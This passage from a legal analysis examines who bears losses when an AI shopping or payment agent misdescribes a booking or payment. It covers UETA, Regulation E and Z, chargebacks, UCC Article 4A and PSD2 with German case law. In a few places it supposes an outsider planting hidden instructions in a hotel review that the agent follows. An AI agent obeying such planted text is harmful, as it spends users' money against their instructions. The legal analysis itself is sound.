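*Quoine* doesn't bind courts in England or the United States, and it leaves the question of language models largely open. The trial judge expected the law to develop when a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The programmer of a deterministic trading system can say what he wanted it to do at a certain price, but the developer of a language model had no particular hotel booking in mind. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems whose output can't be traced to fixed rules and that run without human involvement. However, many hotel systems are still deterministic,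 and the hotel's knowledge is what matters in Maya's case, so the majority's test can often work even if her own agent is a language model.

The majority also stressed that the traders had not bargained for a right to review each deal before it became binding. Maya did reserve a final review, but she arranged it with her provider. The hotel never agreed that its contracts would depend on what her approval screen displayed.

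### Can the user cancel under UETA section 10?

UETA has its own rule on errors in electronic transactions. Some commentators believe that it gives users of shopping agents a broad right to cancel. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002) prints the standard text with its official comment. Section 10(2), which Colorado numbers (1)(b), lets someone avoid an erroneous record only if all these conditions hold:

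1. The error occurred in a transmission "between parties to a transaction".
2. The transaction was automated and involved an individual, so a company can't use the rule for itself.
3. The individual made the error.
4. She made it in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person".
5. That electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
6. On learning of the error, she promptly told the other person about it and said that she had not intended to be bound.
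7. She took reasonable steps to return whatever she had received.
8. She had not used it or gained any benefit from it.

The rule applies to a guest who types 11 nights instead of one on the hotel's own website, which takes the order without a confirmation page. If she reports the error at once and hasn't used the room, she can cancel.

Maya has trouble meeting the third condition because her agent put the wrong word in the summary, and the official comment calls a program's mistake a "system error", which this rule doesn't cover. She could argue that she made her own error when she tapped to approve a room she didn't want. Under the fourth condition, that argument works only if the shopping agent, the only program she dealt with, counts as "the electronic agent of another person".

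There is a case for saying yes. The provider runs the agent on its own servers and controls its design, and Maya can't change the approval screen any more than she can change the hotel's website. The drafters wanted to push operators of automated systems to build in a chance to catch errors, and the provider is the operator of a hosted agent. If the approval screen repeats the false word, Maya has no real chance to catch it.

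But the rest of the rule supports the narrower reading. The individual has to notify "the other person" and return what that person gave her. The room came from the hotel, so this makes sense only if the other person is the hotel. The first condition refers to parties to a transaction, and the provider is normally not a party to the booking. The official comment removes most of the remaining doubt because it describes the program as "the electronic agent of the other party". The broad reading would also penalize a hotel for a bad approval screen it didn't design. A court following the text would probably treat the shopping agent as Maya's own.

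Stern and Greenwood nevertheless write that customers can reverse a transaction if the shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, though they call the law in this area largely untested. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the section similarly and says the right exists "even if the user made the error". The standard text gives the right *only* if the user made the error. Neither interpretation addresses the words "another person". Their advice to show users a confirmation step is still sensible, and they correctly say that a provider's terms can't remove the right where it applies.

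The answer can depend on the wording of a state's statute. Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* refers to the electronic agent "of a person" rather than "of another person", which gives Maya a better argument that her own shopping agent counts. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* omits "by the individual" after "error made", so an agent's mistake might qualify if it arose in dealing with the hotel's system. These differences may be drafting accidents, and a court could read them in line with the uniform text. Maryland has a consumer defence, printed in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, that applies if nobody provided a reasonable method to detect or avoid the error, regardless of whose program was involved. However, it belongs to a statute on software and digital information, so it probably doesn't cover a hotel booking.

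Another part of section 10 may be more useful to Maya. It applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can avoid a record if the procedure would have revealed the error. This covers both machine and human errors. The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own system changes the number to 1,000. If Maya and the hotel had agreed to check every charge against her signed mandate, and the hotel skipped the check, she could avoid the €1,480 order. She would need to have made that agreement with the hotel.

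### What Maya can recover

The result depends mostly on what the hotel did and knew.

| What went wrong | Is she bound to the hotel? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary said "non-refundable" and she didn't read it | Yes | None |
| The agent made an error and the hotel had no reason to know | Almost certainly | A claim against the agent provider |
| The hotel's own data said "refundable" | Not to the no-refund term | The promised refund, or cancellation |
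| The hotel actually knew of the error | No | Cancellation, or a ruling that no contract existed |
| The hotel should have known but didn't | In America probably not; in England probably yes | Cancellation in America |
| An outsider planted false text | Yes, if the hotel was innocent | A claim against the outsider, if anyone can find them, or the provider |
| The summary was wrong but the true terms were also on screen | Yes, unless the hotel misled her | Little against the hotel |

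If the hotel's data was wrong, Maya may not need to cancel the contract. She can argue that the hotel offered a refundable room and her agent accepted, so the hotel would owe her a refund under the contract. If the court decides that the booking conditions override the label, she can argue instead that she is entitled to cancel for misrepresentation.

If an outsider hid an instruction in a guest review on the hotel's website, the hotel will usually be innocent because it didn't write the instruction. But if the hotel learns of the hidden text and leaves it there, the interference can count against the hotel, which then has reason to know that agents are misdescribing its rooms.

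Maya's position on the €1,480 charge depends on whether the hotel or her agent caused the €1,000 discrepancy. If the hotel offered the room at €480 and charged €1,480, there is a valid contract at the lower price, and she can recover the difference without relying on any rule about mistake or misrepresentation. If the hotel always asked for €1,480 and her agent misreported the price, an American court might find under section 163 that she never agreed, in which case she gets her money back and has no room. An English court would probably hold her to the price unless the hotel knew of the mistake, and the hotel would have little reason to suspect one if €1,480 was its normal rate. Card rules may still get her a refund, but that wouldn't decide whether she owes the hotel under the contract.

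## Who bears a disputed payment under US law and card rules?

For Maya, who lives in the United States and pays from an American account, the answer depends mainly on how she paid. If she used a debit card, she will probably bear the loss when her agent exceeds her instructions. A credit card gives her more ways to dispute the purchase, especially if the hotel didn't provide what it promised. A business that sends a wire transfer has the least protection, because its bank can sometimes hold it to an order that nobody at the company authorised. The card networks also have their own rules, which probably settle most everyday disputes.

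### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), a federal statute from 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which limits what a consumer can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer. Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if three things are true:

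1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

If Maya gives someone a card, code or other means of access that she can use to make transfers (an "access device"), that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting them.

Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an official comment from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation E, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker her access device and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. If Maya lends her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $600, the bank owes her nothing. Another comment protects consumers who lose an access device through robbery or fraud. If a caller pretends to be from Maya's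 bank, gets her password and empties her account, the transfer is unauthorised even though she gave him the password.

For a lost or stolen access device, the limits depend on how quickly she reports the problem:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, she can lose at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500.
- If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she has no cap on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

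Under the official comments, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. The bank also has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes. A passkey record would be an obvious piece of evidence for the bank.

### Is an AI agent a "person" with access?

Regulation E, as Lexaris reproduces it, defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that provides it is usually an organisation. Courts don't seem to have decided how the definition applies to AI agents, and the result could depend heavily on how they describe the payment.

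| How a court might describe the payment | Is it unauthorised? |
|---|---|
| The agent is Maya's tool, so she initiated the payment | No, because no other person initiated it |
| The agent provider initiated it with an access device she had supplied | No, even if it exceeded her instructions |
| The provider initiated it with a credential she never supplied | Possibly, if she received no benefit |
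| A criminal stole her credential from the provider and used it | Probably |

The first two descriptions are the most natural, and Maya loses the dispute under both. Showing that the agent is her own tool strengthens the case that the payment is hers. If she argues that the provider is a separate person, the bank can reply that she gave that person access. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, calls this the "access device" trap and thinks sharing a password or a software key with an agent could be enough to trigger it.

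Maya has a better argument with ChatGPT Wallet, which uses payment tokens in place of a card. Under the definition on the CFPB website, an access device is something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. Maya can't use the token herself, so she could argue that it isn't an access device and that she never gave one to the provider. The bank would answer that she connected her card to the wallet so that it could make payments. The bank's reading seems more practical, but a court might prefer hers because Congress wrote the statute to protect consumers.

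Even then, she would have to show that she received no benefit, and the bank would say that the hotel room was a benefit even though she can't cancel it.

The definition may not cover a payment caused by an attack on an agent. If a thief steals Maya's banking password from the provider's servers and uses it, the definition fits because she never gave him access or authority. But if someone hides an instruction in a web page and her agent follows it, the agent makes the payment with the access she gave its provider. The official comment on fraud refers to a person who obtained the access device from the consumer, and this attacker never obtained it. Maya could reasonably argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and the agent only carried it out, but that argument is untested.

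### Can a payment that she approved be unauthorised?

If a consumer sent a payment with her own tap, it usually doesn't count as an unauthorised transfer under Regulation E. The definition requires someone else to have initiated the transfer, and it has no exception for a consumer who misunderstood what she was paying for. Under the official comments, a cash machine withdrawal is unauthorised if someone forced the consumer to make it, but no comment extends this to a consumer who was tricked into making a transfer herself.

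Maya would say that she initiated only €480 of the €1,480 charge and that someone else initiated the rest. If her agent sent the higher amount, the bank can rely on the exclusion for people with access. If the hotel agreed to €480 and then charged €1,480, she has a much better case, because the hotel had no actual authority to take the extra €1,000 and Regulation E separately treats an "incorrect" transfer as an error that the bank must investigate. The bank could still argue that the exclusion applies because she gave the hotel her card details, but that reading would allow any merchant to overcharge.

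Once she reports an error, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for most debit-card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money.

Regulation E doesn't help the user if the agent books a non-refundable room at the right price. The correct amount went to the correct hotel, and the regulation's list of errors doesn't include goods or services that differ from their description.

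### Banks that put the loss on customers

Several large banks changed their policies in autumn 2026 after finding AI agents operating in customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that, in many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms from 24 November. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes a passage under which transactions that an AI agent submits "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that this applies even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection statute provides otherwise, and that the bank accepts no duty to check what the customer allowed. It also reports that JPMorgan Chase blocked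 outside agents that log in with customers' credentials and that PNC restricted payments by unapproved agents.

Citibank made a similar change. Its new terms treat an agent's acts as the customer's own even if someone has hacked the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

For consumers, these clauses probably change less than they appear to. A contract can't waive rights under the EFTA, so a bank can't turn an unauthorised transfer into an authorised one by saying so in its terms. If a customer shares her password with an agent that then makes a mistake, she already bears the loss under Regulation E, and the clause adds little. If a thief steals the password from the agent and uses it, the clause conflicts with the statute, and the customer should still get her money back. The greater risk is that she reads the terms and doesn't claim the refund she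 is owed.

The terms also seem aimed at agents that log in to a bank's website, which an agent paying a hotel with a card token doesn't do.

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were reviewing the banks' policies. Such an inquiry could lead banks to rewrite their terms, but it can't remove the exclusion from a federal statute.

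### Credit cards and apparent authority

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, however late she reports it, and the issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. But the cap doesn't apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe, so on this point Maya may be no better off with a credit card than with a debit card.

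In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a credit card for aircraft fuel and told him to use it only for flights carrying its own executives. He also used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held the company liable because it had given him the card voluntarily and the fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the restriction.

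An AI agent with a valid card token is in much the same position as the pilot. A private instruction to book only refundable rooms doesn't limit the agent's apparent authority, but a signed mandate that the hotel has received does.

A cardholder can also create apparent authority by ignoring card statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an office manager secretly obtained a company card and charged hundreds of thousands of dollars to it. The Second Circuit held that the $50 liability cap protected the company only for the early charges. Once the company had reasonable time to check the first statement, its silence gave the issuer reason to think the manager was allowed to use the card. A user whose agent makes weekly purchases under a standing mandate therefore has a strong reason to check the statements.

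Whether the cardholder benefited also matters. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A Connecticut court held that he couldn't complain of unauthorised use because he had profited from the arrangement.

### Why Maya may do better with a credit card

Regulation Z has two further remedies, and neither requires the payment to be unauthorised.

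Under the first, Maya can report a "billing error", which includes a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver "as agreed". She has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. While the issuer investigates, which can take up to two billing cycles or 90 days, she may withhold the disputed amount and the issuer can't report her as late. The issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation, not simply take the merchant's word, before it rejects a complaint that something never arrived as agreed.

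This would help if the hotel's own data feed had described the room as refundable, because she could say the hotel offered one kind of booking and supplied another. Her position is weaker if she stays in the room before disputing the charge, since the rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the customer has accepted. She could also report the extra €1,000 as a billing error if the hotel had agreed to €480.

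The second remedy lets her raise against the issuer most claims that she has against the hotel, including breach of contract. For an ordinary purchase, she has to meet these conditions:

- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address.
- She made a good-faith attempt to settle the matter with the hotel.
- She hasn't yet paid off the charge, because she can recover no more than the amount still outstanding.

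The distance condition could defeat her claim over a hotel in Italy. Whether she meets it depends on where the online purchase took place, which the official comments leave to state or other law. If the purchase counts as made at her home, because she approved the booking there, she meets the condition. If it counts as made at the hotel, she can't use this remedy and has to rely on the billing-error procedure or a chargeback.

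Both remedies depend on what the hotel agreed to. If the hotel clearly offered a non-refundable room and only the agent called it refundable, the hotel delivered what it promised, and Maya has no claim to raise with the card issuer. So a credit card helps her most when she already has a claim against the hotel. She can then keep the money during the dispute, which is considerably better than suing a foreign hotel for €480.

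### Business wires and the approved security procedure

Suppose a company's agent prepares supplier payments and a clerk approves each with a passkey. The summary reads "$4,800 to Delta Paper, usual account", but the order goes out for $48,000 to a new account. Regulation E doesn't apply because the company isn't a consumer. For wires and similar transfers, the main rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that every state has adopted.

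Under Article 4A, a company is bound by a payment order that it authorised. It can also be bound by one that it didn't authorise if the bank meets these requirements:

1. The bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders.
2. The procedure was commercially reasonable, given the customer's size, its usual payments, the alternatives that the bank had offered and what similar banks and customers use.
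3. The bank followed the procedure and any written instruction from the customer that restricted which orders it could accept.
4. The bank accepted the order in good faith.

The customer can still shift the loss back by proving that the order came from neither someone it had entrusted with payments nor someone who got access through a source it controlled. An agent that the customer installed is very likely such a source, so the customer probably can't shift the loss back if a criminal took over the agent.

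Courts developed these rules in cases about stolen passwords. *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) arose after thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six transfers, totaling about $589,000, from a Maine builder's account. The bank recovered or blocked about $243,000. It had required the answers for every payment over $1, so any spying software on the company's computers had constant opportunities to record them. The bank's system marked the transfers as high-risk, but nobody looked at the warnings. The First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable, but left open what duties the company might have had. The bank later settled.

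In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that a Missouri escrow company had to bear the loss after thieves sent $440,000 of its money to an account in Cyprus. The court also held that the bank's security procedure was reasonable. The bank had offered "dual control", under which one employee creates a payment and another must approve it, and the company had twice declined it in writing.

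A bank can fail the good-faith requirement even if its security procedure was reasonable. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* (2011), an employee of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, had answered a fake email that appeared to come from the company's bank. Thieves then sent 93 payment orders for about $1.9 million within a few hours, and roughly $560,000 was never recovered. The federal trial court accepted the security procedure as commercially reasonable before trial, but after the trial it ordered the bank to repay the loss. The company rarely sent wires, and the thieves had overdrawn one of its accounts by $5 million, so the court was not satisfied that the bank had dealt with its customer fairly.

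A passkey would have stopped most of these thefts, and a bank that uses one can more easily show that its procedure is reasonable. But a passkey offers less protection when an agent misdescribes a payment to the person approving it. If the clerk's passkey signed the real order for $48,000, the bank will say that the company authorised it. Dual control wouldn't necessarily help, because two employees who read the same false summary could both approve the payment. To catch the error, the second employee needs to see the payee and the amount in the bank's own app.

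The company's best protection is an instruction to the bank, such as "no payments over $10,000 to new accounts". If the bank agrees to this limit in writing and then ignores it, the bank can't rely on its security procedure to hold the company responsible for an unauthorised payment order. The same limit in the agent's settings doesn't bind the bank, which may never have seen it.

### Wires from a consumer's account

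Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A to consumers' wire transfers as well, because the EFTA has an exemption for them. New York's attorney general is challenging how far that exemption goes. She sued Citibank in 2024, alleging that it failed to protect customers from online fraud and wrongly refused to reimburse them.

In January 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan allowed much of the case to continue. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025), he held that the exemption doesn't rule out EFTA liability when a fraudulent payment order leads to a debit from a consumer's account in connection with a wire. On this view, the exemption covers the transfer between the two banks but not the customer's part of an online wire.

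Citibank appealed. Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit's judges seemed responsive to the bank's argument at the hearing on 6 April. The appeal was still pending on 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) appeared.

The Second Circuit's ruling on which law applies matters to anyone whose agent can send wires. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that under Article 4A, the dispute is about the bank's security procedure. Under the EFTA, the bank would have to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, and showing that its security was reasonable wouldn't be enough to avoid repaying her. A win for New York would help a customer whose password was stolen more than one whose agent made a mistake, because the EFTA's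 exclusion for people the customer gave access to would still apply.

### How a chargeback works

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require their member banks to follow private rules on disputes. These rules go beyond the statutes in some respects. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that all the major networks have zero-liability policies for unauthorised transactions, so a cardholder usually doesn't pay even the first $50. The networks also let the issuing bank reclaim money from a merchant through a chargeback. In outline:

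1. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued her card.
2. The bank chooses a category, such as fraud, a processing error, or goods or services that were not as described, and files a dispute.
3. The network takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which normally takes it from the merchant.
4. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was valid.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

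The dispute category matters because each one has its own deadlines and evidence. If Maya reports fraud, the hotel can respond with proof that she approved the purchase. A strong authentication check can also move a fraud loss from the merchant to the issuing bank, so the fingerprint may determine which business pays without making Maya liable. But reporting fraud would be unwise if nobody stole her card. If the hotel overcharged her, she should dispute the amount.

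For the cancellation, the networks' rules depend largely on whether the hotel properly disclosed its terms before the purchase. Suppose the hotel sent "non-refundable" to the agent, which left it out of the summary. The hotel would argue that it disclosed the term to the software Maya chose to shop with, and Maya would argue that a disclosure has to reach a person. The rules developed around checkout pages that people could read, so the networks will probably have to decide which side is right.

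Banks have trouble judging such disputes. A panel at a banking conference discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to an agent (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). AP2 and Verifiable Intent records could supply some of the evidence banks need.

None of this applies if the agent pays in some other way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new systems, including cryptocurrency-based ones, that may lack the card networks' protections. Maya might save a little on the room but find the payment harder to dispute, and she wouldn't learn this from a summary reading "Hotel Aurora, refundable, €480".

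### Cover for an agent's mistakes

The card networks have also started programmes for AI agents. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give an agent its own payment token, which the user can restrict and the bank can recognise. The token makes it easier to establish that an agent made a purchase and whether it stayed under a price limit, but doesn't determine who pays if the agent kept to the limit and bought the wrong thing.

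American Express has gone further. In April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an "industry-first" commitment, implying that neither Visa nor Mastercard had promised the same by then. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will protect eligible customers from charges that result from an AI agent's error. The published terms describe this as a future benefit, with full conditions to follow, and they include several restrictions:

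- The card must be a US credit card from American Express itself.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its software kit.
- American Express must have received the "purchase intent" that the customer confirmed.
- The purchase must differ from that intent in a way that someone can verify. The terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples of wishes that may be too subjective.
- Where possible, the customer must first have tried to return the purchase.

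The cover would pay the full price and other reasonable costs directly caused by the error. It would supplement the ordinary dispute process.

This cover seems designed for cases like Maya's. She confirmed a refundable room, the agent booked a non-refundable one, and anyone can verify the difference. Her other remedies fail because she can't show that the hotel did anything wrong, but she wouldn't need to show that here. Her original request for "somewhere quiet" would be harder to enforce. And if the text she confirmed left out the word "refundable", the booking would match her recorded intent and the cover wouldn't help.

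### Should banks pay for agents' mistakes?

The Consumer Bankers Association's paper came out of a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups. It acknowledges that consumers may be liable for costly mistakes by their agents, but concludes that immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private rules covering everyone involved, including agent developers. In a later article, the association put more weight on legal clarity. It compared the present to the period when Congress passed the EFTA and argued that clear liability rules had helped electronic payments grow.

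Banks can fairly argue that they don't cause these errors. When Maya's agent misreads a cancellation policy, her bank has only carried out a valid payment and couldn't have prevented the mistake. Making the bank pay would, in effect, give free insurance to the company that wrote the agent. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, told reporters that AI developers must bear responsibility too, according to The Korea Daily.

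Consumer advocates have answered similar arguments in the debate about payment scams. The National Consumer Law Center, which also took part in the bankers' meeting, argues that banks are better able than their customers to detect fraud and absorb losses. It supported the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would have extended the EFTA to people tricked into sending money themselves and divided the loss between the sending and receiving banks. The bill did not pass.

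The advocates' reasoning applies well to agents in one respect. The exclusion for people with access makes sense for a brother or co-worker, whom the consumer knows and can confront. She can't assess a language model that way, and a claim against its provider may not be worth bringing. People at the bankers' meeting doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, because of legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most providers' terms.

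A rule modelled on the 2024 bill would protect Maya if an outsider had defrauded her by planting false text for her agent to read, but it still wouldn't cover a mistake by the agent that involved no fraud. To cover such mistakes, Congress could narrow the exclusion so that it no longer applies to companies that supply payment agents, and let the bank recover the refund from the provider. The consumer would then have one place to complain, and the company that could have fixed the software would bear the loss.

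## Who bears a disputed payment in the EU and the UK?

If a payment was unauthorised, the customer's bank must refund it in both the EU and the UK. The bank can make the customer bear the whole loss only by proving fraud or at least gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond the ordinary. For Maya, the main question is whether she authorised the payment. If she approved €480 to Hotel Aurora and the hotel received €480, she did, even though her agent had wrongly called the room refundable. If €1,480 left her account, the answer depends mainly on the amount her bank had asked her to confirm.

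Suppose now that Maya lives in Germany or England and pays from an account there.

### From consent to refund

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, covers card payments and bank transfers, and each member state has implemented it in its own law. A dispute can go through five steps.

1. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, in the form that she and her bank had agreed.
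2. If she denies consenting, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and that no technical fault affected it. A record showing that someone used her card or banking app is not necessarily enough to prove that she consented or was grossly negligent.
3. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day after learning of it.
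4. The bank can then recover the whole loss from a customer who acted fraudulently, or who broke her security duties on purpose or through gross negligence. If she was only ordinarily careless, she can lose at most €50.
5. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. Even gross negligence doesn't count against her.

Strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs from three categories: something only the customer knows, something only she has and something she is. A passkey can supply both, because Maya needs her phone and her fingerprint to use it.

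Under the second step, a passkey record is useful evidence that may need support, much like a DocuSign certificate in the California courts. But Maya's consent under PSD2 covers the payment's amount and payee, while the cancellation terms belong to her contract with the hotel. She therefore loses at the first step in the €480 variant, and the later steps, which all favour customers, do not apply.

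A customer also has to report an unauthorised payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the debit. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned daily withdrawals that someone made from a man's gold deposit account at Veracash between March and May 2017. The court held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised payment can lose the refund by delaying the report on purpose or through gross negligence, even within the 13 months. A user whose agent shops under a standing mandate should therefore report a strange charge as soon as she notices it.

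European banks have less freedom than Wells Fargo or Citibank to write terms that make consumers bear an agent's mistakes. PSD2 lets a bank and its customer agree on the form of consent, so they could agree that an order from her agent counts as hers. But banks may not depart from the directive to a consumer's disadvantage. A term that treated a hacker's orders as the customer's would remove her refund and the bank's burden of proof, and a court should refuse to apply it. Businesses have weaker protection because they can agree to waive several of these rules.

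### What dynamic linking catches

For most online payments, EU law also requires dynamic linking, which ties the authentication to one amount and one payee. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil XI ZR 20/24* (2026), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, sets out what this involves:

- The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee that she agreed to.
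- The code that the bank accepts has to match them.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

Suppose Maya's banking app shows "€480, Hotel Aurora" and a fault or an attacker then raises the amount to €1,480. The authentication code should no longer work. If the payment goes through anyway, the bank will struggle to prove that she consented to the higher amount.

The rule protects her much less if the agent's summary shows €480 but the banking app shows €1,480, and she confirms both. The code then matches the amount on the bank's screen, and the bank can use it as evidence against her. Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser's payment window, would leave her in the same position. The rule doesn't require the bank to compare its screen with the agent's.

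Maya may have to tap twice for one booking, because using a passkey doesn't by itself make the agent provider's approval screen strong customer authentication. Her bank is responsible for that authentication, but it could arrange for the provider to carry out the check on its behalf. Maya would then see only one screen, and the bank would probably still be responsible for the check. If the screen showed the wrong amount, she could argue that the bank had failed to link the payment to what she agreed.

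Some payments don't need this check, including certain small or low-risk payments and some charges that a merchant makes under an earlier agreement. An agent with a standing mandate may often rely on these exceptions, since the user isn't there to give a fingerprint. The fifth step then protects her from the cost of unauthorised payments, but not from the cost of payments the mandate allowed.

### Customers who confirmed what they didn't understand

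No court in the EU seems to have applied these rules to an AI agent yet. The closest decided cases involve customers who confirmed a payment while someone lied to them about what they were confirming.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil XI ZR 107/24* (2025) concerned a woman who was trying to change her online banking PIN late one Saturday in July 2022. A window warned her that she would lose access unless she installed new security software. Moments later her phone rang, showing her savings bank's number. The caller knew the name of her account manager and the last three entries on her account. The caller asked her to type digits into a card reader, a device that generates a one-time code for each transfer, and to read out the codes.

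The customer kept mistyping, and three attempted transfers of €36,666 failed. The caller suggested continuing the next day. The customer was leaving on holiday, so she took the card reader with her, and that evening she read out more codes. An instant transfer of €35,555 went to a stranger.

The March 2026 case was similar. A self-employed craftsman's wife handled his business payments. She received an email about a compulsory new system called "Covid Intelligence Spa Connect", and then a man posing as a bank employee phoned her on a Saturday and again on the Sunday. She gave him codes that he used to raise the transfer limit and send four payments totalling €39,454.

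The lower courts treated all five transfers as unauthorised. They found that criminals had placed the orders using stolen login details, while the women believed they were setting up software. The banks did not challenge this in the Federal Court of Justice, which saw no legal error. So a valid code generated with the customer's real card did not prove consent.

Both banks nevertheless kept all the money because the customers had been grossly negligent. The Bundesgerichtshof defines gross negligence as an objectively serious and personally inexcusable failure of care, in which someone ignores what should have been obvious to anyone in that situation. In the 2025 case, the woman's device would have shown her that she was entering an account number and an amount of €36,666, which made no sense for installing software. She then had almost a full day to think about the strange call before she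 gave out more codes.

The court accepted that a momentary lapse, from surprise or distraction for example, can together with other circumstances reduce the blame to ordinary negligence. This could help someone who taps an agent's prompt in a hurry. The customer in this case couldn't rely on it because she had made an appointment for the second call. The court also upheld the finding that neither the bank's number appearing on her phone nor her unfamiliarity with this way of using the card reader was enough to excuse her.

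The customers in both cases also argued that their banks hadn't required proper strong authentication. That failure would have protected them from bearing the loss despite their gross negligence. In the 2025 case, the customer complained that the bank hadn't required strong authentication for logging in to the account. The court held that this protection depends only on the authentication of the disputed payment.

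In a 2026 case, the complaint was that the card reader displayed the payee's account number but not the name. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the name didn't have to appear on the device. The bank could rely on what its online banking page would have displayed if the customer had used the device as agreed, instead of reading codes to a caller. The court left open whether an account number alone could ever be enough, and whether a bank that required two proofs of identity but neglected dynamic linking would lose its claim.

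A bank might use the 2026 ruling against a customer who approves payments through an agent and never opens the bank's page. The argument would be weaker than it was against the craftsman, because his wife had broken the terms by giving codes to a caller, while a customer whose bank allows agents has used the service as intended. The bank would then have to show the customer who the payee is in a place where she would look.

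### A prompt that was too vague

A German local court reached a different result because of the wording of a prompt. In AG Freising's *Grobe Fahrlässigkeit bei Registrierung eines neuen Geräts* (2025), a man was selling an engine cover through online classifieds. A supposed buyer sent him a link for receiving the payment securely, and he entered his credit card details on the linked page. At 11:07 pm someone asked to register his card on a different phone. The app he used to approve card payments displayed, in German, "Please confirm that you want to change the registration." He thought this was part of the secure payment process and confirmed it. At 11:42 pm the new phone approved a card payment of €2,647.80.

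The court had little sympathy for his behaviour and thought he should have become suspicious at several points. But it found him negligent rather than grossly negligent, because the prompt didn't show that he was registering a new phone, or that the phone could then approve payments from his account. The prompt also had no clear warning, although the step was especially likely to cause damage. The bank had to restore the €2,647.80.

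The reason the vague wording helped him matters for AI agents. One explanation is that a person can't be grossly careless in misunderstanding a prompt that isn't self-explanatory. On that reasoning, a bad summary from Maya's own agent would also help her, whoever wrote it. The other explanation is that a bank can't blame customers for misunderstanding the bank's own words. That wouldn't help Maya, because the provider wrote the summary without the bank's involvement. AG Freising used both lines of reasoning. It followed a view expressed by the regional court in Landshut, but it is only a local court, so judges elsewhere in Germany may disagree.

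The first explanation could help the engineer in a dispute over carelessness, because "delete old test records" reveals even less about the command's consequences than "change the registration" did. But the registration case concerns a bank's claim under payment law, and the client's claim would depend on other rules.

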